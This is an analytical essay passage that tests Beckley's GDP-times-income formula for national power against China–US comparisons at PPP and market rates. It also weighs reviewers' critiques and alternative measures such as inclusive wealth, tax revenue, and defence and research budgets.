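Many conflicts are no help in choosing between GDP and Beckley's formula, because one side had both the larger economy and the higher GDP per person, so both measures favour it. The measures favour different sides only when the population ratio of the larger economy to the smaller one exceeds the square of their GDP ratio. China and the United States meet this condition at PPP, since China's GDP is 1.37 times that of the United States, the square of 1.37 is 1.9, and China's population is 4.1 times as large.

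The formula also fails in some of these informative cases. Japan defeated China in 1894–95, although Maddison's figures for 1890 put China's GDP at 5.1 times Japan's. The formula reduces that ratio to 2.7 but still wrongly predicts a Chinese victory.

### China's score in 2026

IMF forecasts from October 2025 allow a calculation at both conversion rates. The GDP figures come from Statistics Times, and China's GDP per person comes from its *China GDP per capita* (2026).

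| 2026 | GDP | GDP per person | Score relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $31.8 trillion | $92,883 | 100% |
| China at PPP | $43.5 trillion | $31,023 | 46% |
| China at market rates | $20.6 trillion | $14,730 | 10% |

The newer market-rate figures from Voronoi give 11%. The conversion rate matters more here than in a comparison of GDP because it enters the formula twice. Using PPP instead of market rates multiplies China's GDP by 2.1 and its score by about 4.5.

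Beckley concluded in 2018 that trends were mostly in America's favour. Since 2021 that has been true only at market exchange rates, where China's score fell from about 14% to 10% of the American level. At PPP it rose from 35% to 46%. On the Lowy Institute's projection, it would reach 57% by 2050, even though China's lead in total GDP would by then be shrinking. The score would keep rising because higher output per person and a smaller population both increase it.

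### Subtracting basic needs directly

A more direct way to estimate what is left is to subtract the same basic living cost, c, for every person in both countries:

surplus = GDP − c × population

At PPP, China has the larger surplus if c is below about $11,000 a year. If c is $5,000, its surplus is 21% larger than America's. To reproduce Beckley's 46%, c would have to be about $23,000, or three-quarters of China's output per person.

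Chinese people consume much less than that. In the 2021 price survey, household consumption, including health care and schooling provided by the state, was about 45% of China's GDP. At that share, consumption in 2026 would be about $14,000 a person. Even if all of this consumption were essential, China's surplus would be 88% of America's at PPP. At market rates it would be about 42%, still four times Beckley's figure.

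This calculation leaves out security costs and wasteful investment, so it overstates China's usable surplus. Americans would also resist living on a Chinese budget, which makes much of the American surplus hard for a government to claim. Still, the result suggests that Beckley is right to subtract the costs of a large population but that his formula subtracts too much.

### The choice of weights

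In *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, introduced by Layne, Emma Ashford reviews the book in which Beckley expanded his argument. She finds his formula better than GDP or CINC as a rough guide to power, but objects that it does not directly count investment flows, human capital or security costs, several of which are central to his own case. She also says he counts domestic security in China's military costs but leaves the National Guard and a special fund for war spending out of America's.

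The formula also gives GDP and GDP per person equal weight, and no theory says that it should. A more general version is

power = GDP × (GDP per person)^b

where b is the weight on income. Setting b to 0 gives GDP, and setting it to 1 gives Beckley's formula.

| Weight on income, b | China relative to the US at PPP | At market rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 137% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 104% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 26% |
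| 1 | 46% | 10% |

At purchasing power parity, China leads only if b, the weight on income per person, is below about 0.29. At market exchange rates, the United States leads at any positive b. Beckley's tests support giving income per person some weight, but they compare b = 1 with other common measures, so they don't show that 1 is the best value.

### Poor countries that became great powers

A government can concentrate resources on a few goals even when most of its people are poor. Joshua Shifrinson, another reviewer, points to Germany and the Soviet Union, which became great powers while holding down their people's living standards. By Beckley's own estimate, the United States had nearly nine times the Soviet Union's net resources, yet the two competed as superpowers for more than forty years.

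Beckley replies that the Soviet Union was a stronger rival than China is. The Soviet economy was about 60% as large as America's, and its income per person was about half the American level. He puts China's income per person at only 20% of that level. The Soviet Union also spent more on defence than the United States did, matched American technology in many military fields and had an army that might have overrun central Europe. He argues that China probably could not even conquer Taiwan.

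The economic part of this reply is weaker now. Multiplying 60% by 50% gives the Soviet Union a score of 30%, compared with China's 46% at PPP. PPP is the fairer basis because the rouble did not trade freely, so Western economists had to estimate Soviet output from purchasing power. At market rates, China is still far below the Soviet level.

Shifrinson also notes that Beckley briefly suggests American dominance would end when another state reached half of America's capabilities. If China's GDP keeps growing about two percentage points a year faster than America's, its score at PPP will pass 50% of America's in about 2028. Beckley's threshold also covers military power, so passing 50% on this formula alone would not show that China had met it.

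Layne adds that a country can challenge American power without matching it worldwide. China's main aim is to dominate East Asia, where its forces are close to home and the United States must operate across an ocean. Beckley accepts that China could temporarily keep American forces out of the sea and air within a few hundred miles of its coast, but thinks it would struggle to sustain major operations further away.

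### Whether new technology changes the rules

The third reviewer, Mauro Gilli, doubts that past conflicts can show who will win a competition over new technology. He suggests that if automation replaces many workers, China's shrinking workforce could become an advantage, while the United States would have to find work or income for a growing population.

Beckley replies that the United States already dominates the industries involved. He says its share of value added in AI, computing, robotics, biotechnology and several other fields is three to six times China's. He also argues that automation would hurt China more, because China depends more on low-skilled jobs and its people have less schooling.

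His answer fits AI better than robotics. America's leading AI developers earn about ten times as much as China's, but China now installs about nine times as many factory robots as the United States. Income per person is also a poor guide to a country's best work in a single field. China's income per person is 16% of the American level at market exchange rates, but its best AI models are only months behind America's.

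### Measuring technology separately

Brooks and Wohlforth, political scientists at Dartmouth College, argued in 2016 that no single number can measure a country's power. They measure military, economic and technological capacity separately, because a country may be unable to turn strength in one into strength in another. Earlier rising powers, such as Germany before the First World War, had roughly the same level of technology as the leading power. China was the first rising power to approach the leading power in economic size while still far behind it technologically.

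China has come closer to the United States in what it puts into technology than in what it gets out. Its research spending rose from about 10% of the American total in 2000 to about half in 2011, and it awarded nearly as many doctorates in science and engineering as the United States. But the United States received $105 billion a year in royalties and licence fees from abroad, while China received less than $1 billion. By 2022 China's receipts had grown to about $13 billion, according to World Bank data, still only about a tenth of the American amount.

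Modern weapons also make it harder to turn money into military strength. Brooks and Wohlforth report that a combat aircraft took about 5 years to develop in the 1960s and now takes 15 to 20. Designers and manufacturers learn largely by trial and error, so a country can't simply buy decades of experience.

Because weapons stocks build up slowly, current budgets are a misleading guide to what a country owns. Suppose one country has long spent $100 billion a year on weapons that last 25 years, so it owns $2.5 trillion worth. A rival that has spent $20 billion a year owns $500 billion worth. If the rival raises its spending to $100 billion a year, it will own $1.3 trillion after ten years, or 52% as much as the first country, and will need 25 years to catch up.

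China has moved faster in some fields than Brooks and Wohlforth expected. They cited its dependence on Russian jet engines and the limited loads its carrier aircraft could take off with. Since then China has fitted its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines, and in November 2025 it commissioned the *Fujian*, a carrier whose catapults can launch heavier aircraft. Their general point still stands, because a few advanced weapons don't make a force that can fight anywhere in the world.

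### Inclusive wealth

Brooks and Wohlforth also criticise GDP for counting a year's production without showing what a country owns or uses up. They cite estimates from the 2000s that pollution cost China between 3% and 12% of its GDP a year. As an alternative, they suggest the United Nations' inclusive wealth measure, which adds three kinds of assets:

inclusive wealth = manufactured capital + human capital + natural capital

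Manufactured capital includes buildings and machines, human capital covers education, skills and health, and natural capital covers minerals and ecosystems. In 2010 the three totaled about $144 trillion for the United States and $32 trillion for China, a ratio of 4.5 to 1.

Human capital accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. The estimate puts it at $13.4 trillion in China and $99.6 trillion in the United States, so the average Chinese person has about 3% as much as the average American. By contrast, the schooling-based index used earlier puts a Chinese worker's skills at 72% of the American level. Most of the difference between the two measures comes from the UN's method, which values skills by what people earn, so low Chinese wages, converted at market rates, make China's stock of skills look small.

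Inclusive wealth thus repeats much of the market-rate comparison, so it is not an independent check. The 2010 figures also predate much of China's investment boom.

### Defence and research budgets

Tax revenue is a more direct measure of how much output a government can use. Chinese governments at all levels collect about a quarter of GDP, and American ones about 30%. At those shares, China's public revenue in 2026 would be about 14% larger than America's at PPP and 45% smaller at market rates. Both results are far more favourable to China than the result of Beckley's formula. Tax figures also leave out the lending that the Chinese state directs through the banks it owns.

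The table compares what the two countries spend on defence and research. The defence figures are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The research figures come from the OECD and China's statistics bureau and include spending by companies.

| | United States | China at market rates | China at PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, 2024 | $997 billion | $314 billion (31%) | about $640 billion (64%) |
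| Research and development, 2023 | about $956 billion | about $471 billion (49%) | about $917 billion (96%) |

The percentages show China's spending relative to America's. China's defence budget buys both cheap local labour and advanced equipment, so its real value probably lies between the two figures.

Analysts also disagree about what counts as defence spending. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute estimated that China spent $711 billion in 2022, close to the American budget. Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham put Chinese spending at a little over a third of comparable American spending in 2024, partly because they included American costs that fall outside the main defence budget. Their estimate is more convincing because it applies the same definition to both countries.

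China spends about 1.7% of its GDP on defence and the United States 3.4%. If China doubled its share to match, its budget would be nearly 30% larger than America's at PPP and about 37% smaller at market rates. The Soviet Union devoted a far larger share of a smaller economy to its armed forces for decades, so average income would not prevent China from doubling its share. The extra money would still take many years to produce a comparable stock of weapons and people trained to use them.

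China's research spending at PPP has risen from about half the American level in 2011 to nearly the same level, though PPP probably overstates it somewhat. China spends about 7% of its research money on basic science, compared with about 15% in the United States, and puts more into developing products. That helps its firms improve existing technology but makes the country more dependent on discoveries made elsewhere.
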